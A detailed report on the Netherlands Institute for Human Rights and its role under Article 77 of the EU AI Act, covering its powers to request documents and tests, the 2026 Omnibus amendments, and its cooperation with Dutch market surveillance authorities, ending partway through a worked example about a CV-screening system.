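# The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as a fundamental-rights authority under the EU AI Act

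## What is the Institute, and why does the AI Act give it a role?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) is an independent public body in Utrecht. It reports on human rights in the Netherlands, advises the government and parliament, and rules on complaints of discrimination. Since November 2024 it has also been a fundamental-rights authority under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Fundamental-rights authorities are national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, and Article 77 of the Act requires every member state to publish a list of them. The Dutch list has six bodies, and the Institute has the widest remit.

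### Two bodies in one

The *Wet College voor de rechten van de mens* (Staatsblad, 2011), an Act of 24 November 2011, created the Institute. The Equal Treatment Commission already handled discrimination complaints. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, said in a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the bill would turn that commission into the Institute and add the tasks of a national human rights institution.

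The Institute has two capacities, and its powers differ considerably between them. As the national human rights institution, it follows a model that the United Nations General Assembly endorsed in 1993. Its work in this capacity includes an annual report on human rights in the Netherlands, public education, and advice on bills, which it may give unasked. This work covers the full breadth of human rights, according to the Institute's *Wetsevaluatie* (2022), an evaluation of its founding Act.

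As the equality body, the Institute works more like a court. People who believe they have suffered discrimination that breaches Dutch equal-treatment law can ask it to investigate and give a written, reasoned ruling. Works councils and interest groups can also ask, as can organisations that want to know whether their own conduct is lawful. The Institute may also investigate systematic discrimination on its own initiative.

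These rulings are not binding, so an employer who loses can ignore the outcome. Most respondents do react, though, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) about three evaluations covering 2017 to 2022. Outside evaluators found that somewhat more than three quarters of the rulings that established discrimination led the respondent to take measures. The Institute's own figure, which counts both measures and redress for the victim, was over 80 percent. Neither figure measures how far the response went. The Institute saw no need to make its rulings binding. Many people contact the Institute, but it issues only about 150 rulings a year.

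Its powers of investigation are stronger. Under Article 6 of the founding Act, the Institute can demand any information and documents it reasonably needs for its work. Everyone must comply, with exceptions for national security, professional secrecy and the risk of incriminating oneself or a close relative. Article 7 lets it inspect premises, though it may not enter a home without the resident's consent. Under Article 13, it can ask a court to declare discriminatory conduct unlawful, forbid it, or order the offender to undo its effects. This power and the power to give rulings apply only to equal treatment. If an AI system threatens the right to a fair trial or to social security, and nobody alleges discrimination, the Institute can still investigate and publish, but it cannot give a ruling.

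The Institute also cannot rule on what Dutch lawyers call unilateral government action, where the state exercises its authority over a citizen, as in a police check. This gap is awkward for AI because policing and migration control are among the areas where the AI Act identifies high risks. In its September 2025 letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties said it was still working out how the law might be extended to such action.

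The two capacities are also in tension, because a body that decides disputes has to look neutral, while a human rights institution is supposed to press the government for change. The Institute at first chose not to separate the two functions fully, because individual complaints often revealed structural problems. It has since changed its position, and its 2025 governance rules distinguish more sharply between members who decide cases and members who do research and advice. Its independence from government is less in doubt, since the international alliance that accredits human rights institutions gave it A status, the highest grade, in 2020.

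### Fundamental rights in a product-safety law

The AI Act needs a body like the Institute because it is designed as a product-safety law. It follows the EU's standard scheme for such laws, the New Legislative Framework, as the Institute explains in *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), its overview for supervisors and policymakers. In that scheme, manufacturers assess whether their own products meet the rules, private bodies certify the more complicated ones, and market surveillance authorities check afterwards. In the AI Act, a market surveillance authority is the public body that checks whether AI systems comply and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines.

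The scheme works well for technical defects. It does not normally cover fundamental rights explicitly, and they fit it badly because inspectors have no general checklist for testing a system against them. The rights at stake depend on where the system is used. The Institute notes that an AI system that helps judges soon affects the right to a fair trial, while that right matters much less for a system that decides on mortgages. An inspectorate experienced in product defects may well fail to recognise a fundamental-rights problem. On the enforcement side, the Act's main response was to bring the bodies that already work on these rights into market surveillance.

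Their role under Article 77 concerns high-risk AI systems, the strictest category that the Act still permits, and specifically those that Annex III lists by area of use. There are eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, and life and health insurance
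- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and elections

Some of these areas have already produced Dutch cases. A student complained to the Institute that exam-surveillance software failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. The Institute writes that such software would count as high-risk under the Act. Drivers for the taxi platforms Uber and Ola went to court over automated dismissals, and in 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found both improper dismissal and prohibited automated profiling. The Act exempts some systems in the eight areas from the full rules if they meet specific conditions. A separate group of high-risk systems, AI in products such as medical devices and toys, falls under Annex I and outside Article 77.

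The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Many descriptions still give that date, including the Institute's own overview, which is based on the text in force in November 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed that date. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates.

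The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the new start date, it may keep selling that model without extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool first sold in the autumn of 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

In August 2026 the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), the Dutch privacy regulator, nonetheless told certain organisations to prepare now for a test that becomes mandatory in December 2027, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt*. From then on, they must carry out the test before they use high-risk systems.

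### How the Institute came to be on the list

The choice of the Institute was expected. In May 2024 the AP and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure, advising the government on AI supervision with other regulators, recommended the Institute and the AP as fundamental-rights authorities. The Institute agreed, with conditions, in its *Position Paper Grondrechtentoezicht AI* (27 September 2024). It argued that it had experience across all human rights and, in principle, already held the necessary powers, though its legal mandate still had to be checked to see whether it needed additions.

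Member states had to publish their lists by 2 November 2024, and the Netherlands missed that date. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Akkoord gevraagd op Kamerbrief inzake vaststelling van autoriteiten* (2024), an internal memo of 11 November from the economics ministry, explains that the AI Act refers to EU law "protecting fundamental rights" without specifying which laws. The interior and justice ministries therefore had to work out which Dutch bodies enforce such law, and this took longer than they had expected. After contact with the Commission, the Netherlands got an extension of a few weeks.

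The government informed parliament on 19 November 2024, in a letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2024) that two state secretaries also signed, and it shared the list with the Commission the same day. The ministers named the Institute in both its capacities, as national human rights institution and as equality body. The one-page annex, *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024), divides the work as follows:

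- **Fundamental rights in the broad sense**, meaning the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: the Institute.
- **Data protection law**: the AP.
- **Supervision of the courts in their judicial tasks**: the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, and the governing boards of two appeal tribunals, the Centrale Raad van Beroep and the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven.

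The last four are there to protect the independence of judges. They already supervise how the courts handle personal data in their judicial work, and they now also cover AI used in the courts. In the letter, the ministers described the five bodies other than the Institute as authorities for data protection law. The Institute is therefore the only one of the six responsible for the other rights in the Charter, from non-discrimination to education and social security.

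The Institute announced its new role in January 2025. An English version of the announcement, the Human Rights Board's *College becomes fundamental rights supervisor Artificial Intelligence* (2025), translates the Institute's name literally. Nico Schrijver, then interim president, cited the childcare benefits affair as proof that algorithms can endanger human rights. In that affair, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Schrijver said the Institute was "well able and eager" to take on the task if the government met its conditions.

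Both the letter and the list describe the selection as provisional. The ministers called it a "living document" because they were still examining whether to add other authorities and had yet to decide who would do the market surveillance. They wanted to consider the two questions together. A year later, in December 2025, the Institute's overview still listed the same six bodies. Article 2.4 of the draft Dutch implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, which the government put out for consultation in 2026, makes the interior minister responsible for the list but does not name any bodies. If parliament passes the act in that form, the minister could add a body without changing the statute.

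The Netherlands has named six authorities, a modest number by European standards. The Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2025) counted 210 authorities in 25 of the 27 member states on 2 May 2025, or a little over eight per country. Greece had named four, and Paolucci notes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that Italy had missed the deadline. The Dutch arrangement is more concentrated than its total suggests, because four of the six bodies deal only with the courts. That leaves the Institute and the AP for an AI system in a school, a benefits office or a personnel department. Other countries have also named ombudsmen, but the Dutch National Ombudsman is not on the list. The Institute calls the Dutch approach "fairly centralised". Citizens and inspectors have fewer bodies to choose from, but a great deal then depends on the capacity of the Institute, which issues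 150 rulings a year.

As the Ministerie van Economische Zaken explained to parliament, Article 77 supports existing authorities when AI turns up in the field they already oversee. It does not create a regulator, so the term fundamental rights "supervisor", used in several of these texts and in the title of the Institute's English announcement, can mislead. The article mainly gives these authorities access to documents about high-risk systems and lets them ask for technical tests. Since the 2026 amendment, they request the documents through the market surveillance authority. They can use these powers only where their existing mandate calls for it. The ministers also expected no effective work under the Act before the high-risk rules applied, so by their reasoning the practical start has moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

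Being on the list does not give the Institute the power to impose fines either. The chapters of the 2011 Act on its tasks and powers include no such power, at least as first published in the Staatsblad, and Article 3.7 of the draft implementing act lets only market surveillance authorities impose fines. If a company's hiring system disadvantages women, the Institute may issue a non-binding ruling, but only a market surveillance authority could fine the company under the AI Act.

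## What documents and tests can the Institute ask for?

In July 2026 the EU rewrote the Institute's power to get documents under Article 77 of the AI Act, but left its power to ask for a technical test unchanged.

The Institute has to request documents from the market surveillance authority. That authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material without undue delay from the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, or from the deployer, which uses it in its work. For most Annex III systems, that authority will be the AP if parliament passes the draft implementing act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced this procedure. Under the 2024 text, the Institute could request documents directly from the provider or deployer and only had to inform the market surveillance authority.

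The old wording is still easy to come across. Even the European Commission's *Article 77* page, on its help site for the Act, showed it, under a notice that the text predated the Omnibus. The independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page prints both versions, which differ as follows:

| | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the Institute asks | Anyone who holds the documents | The market surveillance authority |
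| Duty towards that authority | Inform it of the request | Close cooperation and mutual assistance |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III | No stated limit |
| Material | Documentation | Information or documentation |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable, sent electronically |
| Speed | No rule | Without undue delay |
| Testing | Reasoned request to the market surveillance authority | Unchanged |

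The direct route in the 2024 text never took effect. Article 77 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the amendment came the month before.

### The conditions on a request for documents

Older descriptions of Article 77 confine it to the eight areas of Annex III, which is correct for the 2024 text. The new first paragraph has no such limit. As worded, it also lets the Institute ask about AI in a medical device, which falls under Annex I, or about a general-purpose model. In *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary on the 2024 text, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) regretted the old limit because general-purpose AI can also threaten fundamental rights. However, the legislators presented the amendment as a clarification of how authorities cooperate rather than as an extension, so a market surveillance authority might still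 argue for a narrower reading.

The Institute must also need the material to carry out its mandate effectively. Neither the 2024 text nor the current one specifies who decides whether it does. Under the 2024 text, the Institute would have decided first, and a company that disagreed would have had to refuse the request. The Institute now gets access through the market surveillance authority, which must grant it "subject to the conditions specified in this Article". That wording could allow the authority to assess the need itself.

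Only the paragraph on testing calls for a reasoned request, so the Institute should have to explain less when it asks for documents. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the Institute's Irish counterpart, defended this point in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), which comments on draft guidance from the European Commission. IHREC accepted that a request should contain some minimum of reasoning, but did not accept that an authority could refuse a request for not giving more.

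A request must stay within the requesting body's jurisdiction. This restricts the AP more than the Institute, whose mandate is broader. A request based on a right that exists only in Dutch law could still fall outside Article 77, which is meant for bodies that supervise or enforce EU law. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler find that phrase ambiguous and prefer a broad reading, under which any public body that safeguards EU Charter rights qualifies. According to IHREC, the Commission's draft guidance also took a broad view.

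The rule on format matters because the documents have different readers. Human rights lawyers need documents they can follow without an engineer's training, while anyone checking the numbers needs more than a plain-language summary. IHREC therefore wanted the requesting body to choose the format and to get raw material on request. The final text similarly combines accessible language with a machine-readable format, but it does not say who chooses the format.

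### Confidentiality, and the exception for police and migration

Article 78's confidentiality rules, which the Omnibus left unchanged, cover everything the Institute obtains under Article 77. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces them in full. The rules protect trade secrets and source code, ongoing inspections and legal proceedings, and national security and classified information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

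These rules may be especially awkward for the Institute. Its rulings are not binding, so much of their effect depends on publicity, and a published ruling will persuade fewer people if it has to leave out how a system works. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler raise a similar worry about sharing findings with civil society.

Stricter confidentiality rules apply when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use biometric, law-enforcement or migration systems. National authorities that have exchanged information about such a system in confidence must consult both the authority that supplied it and the authority using the system before disclosing it, if disclosure would endanger public and national security. The exchange may not include sensitive operational data.

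If a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority built the system itself, the technical documentation must stay on that authority's premises. Only staff of the market surveillance authority with the right security clearance may see it or a copy. On that wording, the Institute cannot read the documentation. The restriction does not cover a system that the police buy from a company, because the company is then the provider. The Institute's access could therefore depend on whether the police built or bought a risk-profiling tool, although this makes no difference to the person being profiled.

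### Which documents could the Institute obtain?

For a high-risk system, the Act requires a fairly large paper trail. The Institute could ask for:

- **Technical documentation**, which the provider must draw up before it sells the system. It covers the system's purpose and general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and what human oversight the system needs.
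- **Logs**, the automatic records of events while the system runs.
- **Risk and quality management records**, and the provider's plan for monitoring the system after sale.
- **The provider's reasons for treating a system as not high-risk**, where it falls in an Annex III area but the provider relies on an exemption.
- **Fundamental rights impact assessments**, which certain deployers must carry out.

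In a discrimination case, the technical documentation is probably the most useful of these. The provider must record there its assumptions about the people or groups on whom customers will use the system. If a recruitment tool ranks women lower, the file might show that the provider trained it on the careers of past employees, most of them men. It may not show the tool's error rates for women and for men. IHREC lists error rates by protected characteristic among the facts an authority may need to establish an infringement.

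The old text covered only "documentation", while the new text also covers "information". The market surveillance authority must provide access, "including" by requesting material from the provider or deployer. This wording suggests that the authority may also have to share material it already holds with the Institute, such as its own inspection reports.

Almost none of the documentation for high-risk systems is required yet. The duties to write technical documentation, keep logs and assess the impact on fundamental rights start only when the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Until then, a Dutch employer or benefits office can truthfully tell the Institute that it has no such documents, and for systems under the grace period that may stay true for years. Providers of general-purpose models already have obligations under the Act, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises those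 models, and it is unclear how much a Dutch authority could pass on.

The Institute would presumably also have to send requests about some complete systems to the AI Office, because the Office acts as the market surveillance authority for them. Under the Omnibus, the Office has sole supervision, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, and of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Most outside organisations that only use such a system remain under national supervision.

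### Asking for a technical test

Documents show what a provider intended and measured, which may differ from what the system does. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has infringed EU fundamental-rights law, the Institute can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a test of the system. Article 77 does not let the Institute run the test itself, but the authority must organise one within a reasonable time and involve the Institute closely.

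The Act does not prescribe the kind of test. Article 77 does not refer to the Act's detailed rules on trials in real-world conditions, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler infer that an authority may ask for any type of test. For a hiring tool, a simple test would be to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

The phrases "close involvement" and "reasonable time" leave a lot of room for interpretation. In the draft guidance that IHREC describes, close involvement meant that the market surveillance authority consults the fundamental-rights authority on the test plan, shares detailed outputs and conclusions, and has a contact person present during the test. A reasonable time depended on urgency, complexity and the market surveillance authority's capacity. IHREC wanted involvement at every stage, maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks.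 It also argued that a file nobody at the requesting body can understand is by definition insufficient, and so would itself justify a test. That seems right, since the documents are meant to let the authority reach a conclusion.

The power to request testing remains narrower than the power to request documents. The paragraph on testing still refers to "the high-risk AI system", so the Institute may be able to obtain documents about an ordinary chatbot but not have it tested. It is also doubtful that anyone can demand a test before December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

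### The dispute over the 2026 change

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the November 2025 proposal for the amending regulation, described its amendments as technical and gave this as the reason for not carrying out an impact assessment. In recital 36 of the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council call the new Article 77 an important governance mechanism and present the new route as a way to strengthen cooperation between fundamental-rights authorities and market surveillance authorities. There is also a practical argument that a company with one contact point does not have to answer the same question from several authorities.

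The Institute objected during the negotiations in *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a letter of 13 March to the Dutch Senate. It argued that fundamental-rights authorities would no longer be able to investigate high-risk systems independently. It also argued that the indirect route would give market surveillance authorities extra work and needlessly strain relations between the two. The Institute noted that the Dutch government had not taken up the issue in its negotiating position.

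The Institute also sent the senators a joint statement of 12 March 2026 by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions. The networks expected delays and filtering of information, and feared that their members would depend on another authority's capacity and willingness to act. They thought the change could conflict with an EU directive on equality bodies. They also objected that the new duty of mutual assistance could tie up staff and compromise independence, and suggested moving it to a recital.

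The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, were less hostile in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They welcomed a central contact point because it would reduce the burden on companies, but warned that making it the only route might be inefficient. The Institute's letter cites this warning but doesn't mention that they welcomed the contact point. The two bodies also wanted the law to state that market surveillance authorities only pass requests on, without assessing whether a request is necessary or proportionate.

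A comparison of the proposal, as Osborne Clarke marked it up, with the regulation adopted in July shows that the critics got some of what they wanted:

- **Speed.** The proposal set no standard. The final text requires access without undue delay, as the EDPB and EDPS had asked.
- **Independence.** The 2024 Act protected the independence of these authorities only in a recital. The proposal added nothing on this to the article itself, while the final version protects their powers and independence in the first paragraph and again in the paragraph on mutual assistance.
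- **Other powers.** Recital 36 now confirms that authorities keep any power they have under other laws to request information directly from companies.
- **Mutual assistance.** The duty stayed in the article, against the wishes of Equinet and ENNHRI.
- **The direct route.** The legislators did not restore it, and they did not forbid market surveillance authorities to assess whether a request is necessary.

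The last point mattered most to the Institute, but the Institute did not get what it wanted. "Without undue delay" is also a weak protection if the two authorities disagree, since Article 77 sets no deadline in days and no procedure for challenging a refusal. However, a reluctant provider may respond faster to a market surveillance authority, which can fine companies, unlike the Institute.

### What can the Institute still demand directly?

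The Institute depends less on Article 77 than its letter suggests, because the Omnibus does not change the Institute's power to demand information under its founding Act of 2011. If an applicant complains that a recruitment tool discriminates, the Institute can already write to the employer and the supplier for information, without establishing that the system is high-risk or waiting for December 2027.

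EU law supports this power in discrimination cases. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies, including their independence, resources and powers. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin; discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation; and discrimination between women and men in social security and in access to goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers equal treatment of women and men at work. According to Equinet and ENNHRI, Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499 requires that equality bodies have effective rights to the information and documents they need to determine whether discrimination has occurred. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler do not take this directive into account when they state that EU law specifies no investigatory powers for equality bodies.

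The two networks feared that the Omnibus would conflict with that article. The final wording removes most of the conflict, because equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under national law. Those bodies lose more in countries where national law gives them few powers. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that equality bodies' powers vary enormously across the EU and that some bodies lack crucial tools.

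The directives do not cover the Institute's work as a human rights institution on matters other than discrimination, such as the right to social security. The UN principles for such institutions call for access to all necessary documents, and Equinet and ENNHRI cite them in support of a right to inspect documents without prior written notice. But the principles are an accreditation standard, and companies do not have to obey them. For this work, the Institute therefore has to rely on its founding Act.

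That Act does not fully replace Article 77. It lets the Institute demand information that already exists, but it does not oblige a provider to write a technical file or give the Institute a right to have a market surveillance authority organise a test. A Dutch statute is probably also harder to use against a provider based abroad, whereas market surveillance authorities have established channels to their counterparts in other member states. For a complaint about a Dutch employer or school, using the Dutch Act will often be quicker. Article 77 is more likely to help when the answer depends on how a foreign product was designed.

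### The Commission's guidance and the first requests

The European Commission has written guidance on Article 77 but does not appear to have published it. Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors' role under EU's AI Act*, reported in October 2024 that the Commission had issued an interpretative note, which the news service MLex had seen. Member states were due to discuss a revised draft on 9 December 2025, and IHREC commented on that draft. It dealt with the 2024 text of the Act, so parts of it, such as those on direct contact with companies, would need rewriting after the Omnibus. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission listed a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, none of them on Article 77.

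The Institute could not make a request under Article 77 before the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. Requests since then have to go through a market surveillance authority, and the draft implementing act would name most of those authorities.

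## How is the Institute meant to work with the market surveillance authorities?

The AI Act requires a market surveillance authority to involve the Institute in three cases: when a provider reports a serious incident that breaches fundamental rights, when the authority finds that an AI system puts those rights at risk, and when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still poses a risk. The Institute has no veto in any of these cases. The table uses the Act's wording since July 2026, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

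| | Who starts the process | What the Institute contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, Article 73(7) | The provider, by reporting the incident | No set role; the authority must inform it | The market surveillance authority |
| Risk to fundamental rights, Article 79(2) | The market surveillance authority, by evaluating the system | Cooperation in the evaluation | The market surveillance authority, in some cases together with the Institute |
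| Compliant but risky, Article 82(1) | The market surveillance authority, after that evaluation | Its opinion, before the authority reaches a finding | The market surveillance authority; the European Commission reviews the measure |

Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if the infringement is widespread. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Institute should probably not expect many reports of such breaches. Whether a hiring tool discriminates indirectly, for example, is a legal question and harder to recognise than a death, and a provider that reports discrimination is admitting that its own product broke the law. The market surveillance authority has seven days to act on a report, but the Act sets no deadline for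 informing the Institute.

The Institute can do more under Article 79, which covers any AI system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including prohibited systems. The authority must "inform and fully cooperate with" the Institute, but only once it has identified a risk to fundamental rights. The Institute can report a risk to the authority itself, since the new Article 77 provides for exchange of information in both directions, but the authority still decides whether it has "sufficient reason" to evaluate the system.

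During an evaluation, companies must cooperate with the Institute as well as with the market surveillance authority. Under Article 3.7 of the draft Dutch implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the authority could fine a company that refuses. This partly makes up for the direct access to documents that the Institute lost in July 2026, but only in cases the market surveillance authority has chosen to take up.

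Article 82 matters because much of the Act concerns how companies design, document and monitor their systems, and a recruitment tool could meet all of those requirements and still put women at a disadvantage. The market surveillance authority must consult the Institute before finding that such a tool still poses a risk, but it does not have to follow the advice. If the authority sees no remaining risk, it can close the case without consulting the Institute.

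### Who supervises what in the Netherlands

The government published the draft implementing act on 20 April 2026. In the accompanying letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), it proposed ten market surveillance authorities. The law firm summary Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* counts eight, apparently because it leaves out the two for the courts. For the areas in Annex III, the division is as follows:

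| Area in Annex III | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and border control, elections | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | The inspectorates for digital infrastructure (RDI) and for the environment and transport (ILT), on behalf of their ministers |
| Credit scores; pricing of life and health insurance | The financial regulators AFM and DNB for financial services, the AP for the rest |
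| Administration of justice | The procurator general at the Supreme Court; the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division for that division's own systems |

The Institute would therefore deal mostly with the AP. The Institute's position is weakest where a court uses AI, because none of the draft's enforcement chapter, including the fines, applies to the two judicial authorities. Those two authorities are also fundamental-rights authorities for the courts.

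The division largely follows what the regulators wanted. On 7 November 2024, after consulting the other regulators, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) sent the government their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening*. They advised against making every sector inspectorate a market surveillance authority, because many lacked the means or had a remit that did not fit product supervision. They recommended that a small group do that work for Annex III, in close cooperation with bodies such as the education and labour inspectorates.

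They also again recommended naming the Institute and the AP as fundamental-rights authorities, and expected both to participate effectively in market surveillance. Cooperation with the sector inspectorates would work only with a clear legal basis for exchanging information, a governance structure and extra money.

### The AP's double role

In a case about hiring or benefits, the Institute would deal with the AP both as the market surveillance authority, which controls access to the documents and makes the decision, and as the data protection authority, which is a fundamental-rights authority like the Institute.

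The draft separates AI supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and no decision under the Act would be valid without that member's vote. The staff would also work separately, except for support services. The government wants AI supervision to be independent of privacy supervision and on an equal footing with it.

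The double role helps the Institute because the AP has more experience with fundamental rights than a typical product inspectorate and is more likely to recognise a problem. But the AP may also be less inclined to ask for help. In a footnote to the 2024 advice, the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur state that the AP can already act whenever processing personal data violates a right in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination. Almost every hiring system processes personal data, so on that view the AP's remit overlaps with a large part of the Institute's.

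In written questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the JA21 party asked which regulator takes the lead when powers overlap and how regulators would settle disputes. The draft's chapter on cooperation has no rule for either. It makes the AP and the economics minister jointly responsible for national coordination, but that responsibility does not include the power to settle a disagreement with the Institute.

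Article 6.2 of the draft would let the economics minister set policy rules for how the AP applies the chapter on cooperation and data sharing. This power has an exception, mainly for policing, migration, justice and elections, where EU law requires a more independent supervisor. For schools, employers and benefits offices, a minister could therefore influence the terms on which the AP works with the Institute, even though the benefits office may itself be part of the government.

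### Is there a clear legal basis for sharing documents?

The draft act does not clearly allow a market surveillance authority to pass documents to the Institute. Three of its articles come close:

- **Article 5.1** lets national competent authorities share information with each other. That group consists of the market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve certification bodies, so it leaves out the Institute.
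- **Article 5.2** lets a market surveillance authority share information with an administrative body that investigates crimes or supervises compliance with the law. A ministerial regulation must first name both sides, and the recipient must need the information for a statutory task connected with AI. It is debatable whether the Institute, which gives non-binding rulings, supervises compliance in this sense.
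- **Article 5.3** concerns fundamental-rights authorities directly. Its first paragraph requires them to make agreements with each other and with the competent authorities, as far as their tasks under Articles 73, 77, 79 and 82 make this necessary, and to publish these as cooperation protocols. The second paragraph permits them to exchange information, including personal data, but only among themselves.

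A protocol can set contact points and deadlines, but it probably cannot create a power to disclose confidential files if the statute does not grant one.

The AP might get around the gap because it is both a fundamental-rights authority and a market surveillance authority. Article 5.3 covers information that a fundamental-rights authority has obtained under any statutory task. Read literally, this would allow the AP to give the Institute files from its market surveillance work. But the AP is on the list only for data protection, and the draft deliberately separates its two tasks, so this reading looks weak. It also would not cover files held by the RDI or by a financial regulator that is not on the list.

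The AI Act itself, which applies directly in the Netherlands, is the firmer basis. Since August 2026, Article 77 has obliged market surveillance authorities to grant access on request, and Articles 73, 79 and 82 oblige them to inform, cooperate and consult on their own initiative. The AP and the RDI took the same view in 2024, writing that fundamental-rights authorities also needed a legal basis, but that this followed directly from the AI Act and needed no separate attention.

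That may be enough for a technical file. It is less clearly enough for logs or test results that contain applicants' personal data, because Article 77 does not mention personal data and a cautious authority might withhold these records or black out names. Extending the second paragraph of Article 5.3 to market surveillance authorities would remove most of the doubt.

### The state of the bill

The April 2026 draft predates the new Article 77, so its Article 5.3 refers to the first and third paragraphs but not to the two new ones, which contain the duty to grant access and the duty of mutual assistance. In April, the government promised to include the Omnibus changes "where necessary and possible".

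On 7 May the justice minister asked the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the judiciary's governing council, for its opinion on the bill. After the consultation, a revised version has to pass the cabinet and go to the Council of State for advice. The government can submit it to parliament only once it has found all the money for it. On 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) and a third member of parliament tabled a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*. They noted that the government had not yet reserved funds for 2028 to equip the authorities, and asked it to list what supervision requires in time for the spring budget of 2027. Because this funding was missing, the bill had probably not reached parliament by then.

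Meanwhile, the AP's own budget will fall by 3.1 million euros from 2026 to 2027, to 56.8 million, according to Monterie (2026) in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*.

The delay leaves the Institute with a right of access under EU law but, for Annex III systems, no Dutch authority with the formal task of granting it. Article 77 has applied since August 2026 and directs the Institute to the market surveillance authority, but according to the April letter, these authorities formally get their task and powers only when the implementing act enters into force. The duty to publish protocols also won't apply until then. The authorities could voluntarily agree on a protocol sooner, and would have good reason to, given how little the draft settles.

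### An example: a CV-screening system

Suppose it is 2028 and parliament has passed the draft unchanged. A Dutch engineering firm uses a CV-screening system that came on the market that year, so the grace period for older systems does not apply. A woman the firm rejected suspects that the system favours men.

If the rejection significantly affected her, she can ask the firm under Article 86 of the AI Act to explain what part the system played in the decision. She can complain to the AP, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to open an investigation. She can also ask the Institute for a ruling, and she does.

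The Institute writes to the firm and the supplier under its founding Act. The firm cannot simply blame the supplier, because, as the Institute tells employers, they are responsible when their recruitment algorithms discriminate. But the firm may not know much about the system. An older survey for the Institute, *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, found that 12 percent of employers used algorithms to select applicants and that employers hardly checked their systems for fairness. The Institute therefore asks the AP for the supplier's technical documentation and explains its suspicion.

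If the AP considers the suspicion serious enough, it opens an evaluation. It can demand full access to the data the supplier used to train and test the system, and to the source code if documents and tests prove insufficient. The Institute can help the AP decide what to check, such as whether the system penalises career breaks, which would affect more women than men. Suppose the AP then tests the system on 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the system recommends 200 of the men and 140 of the women.

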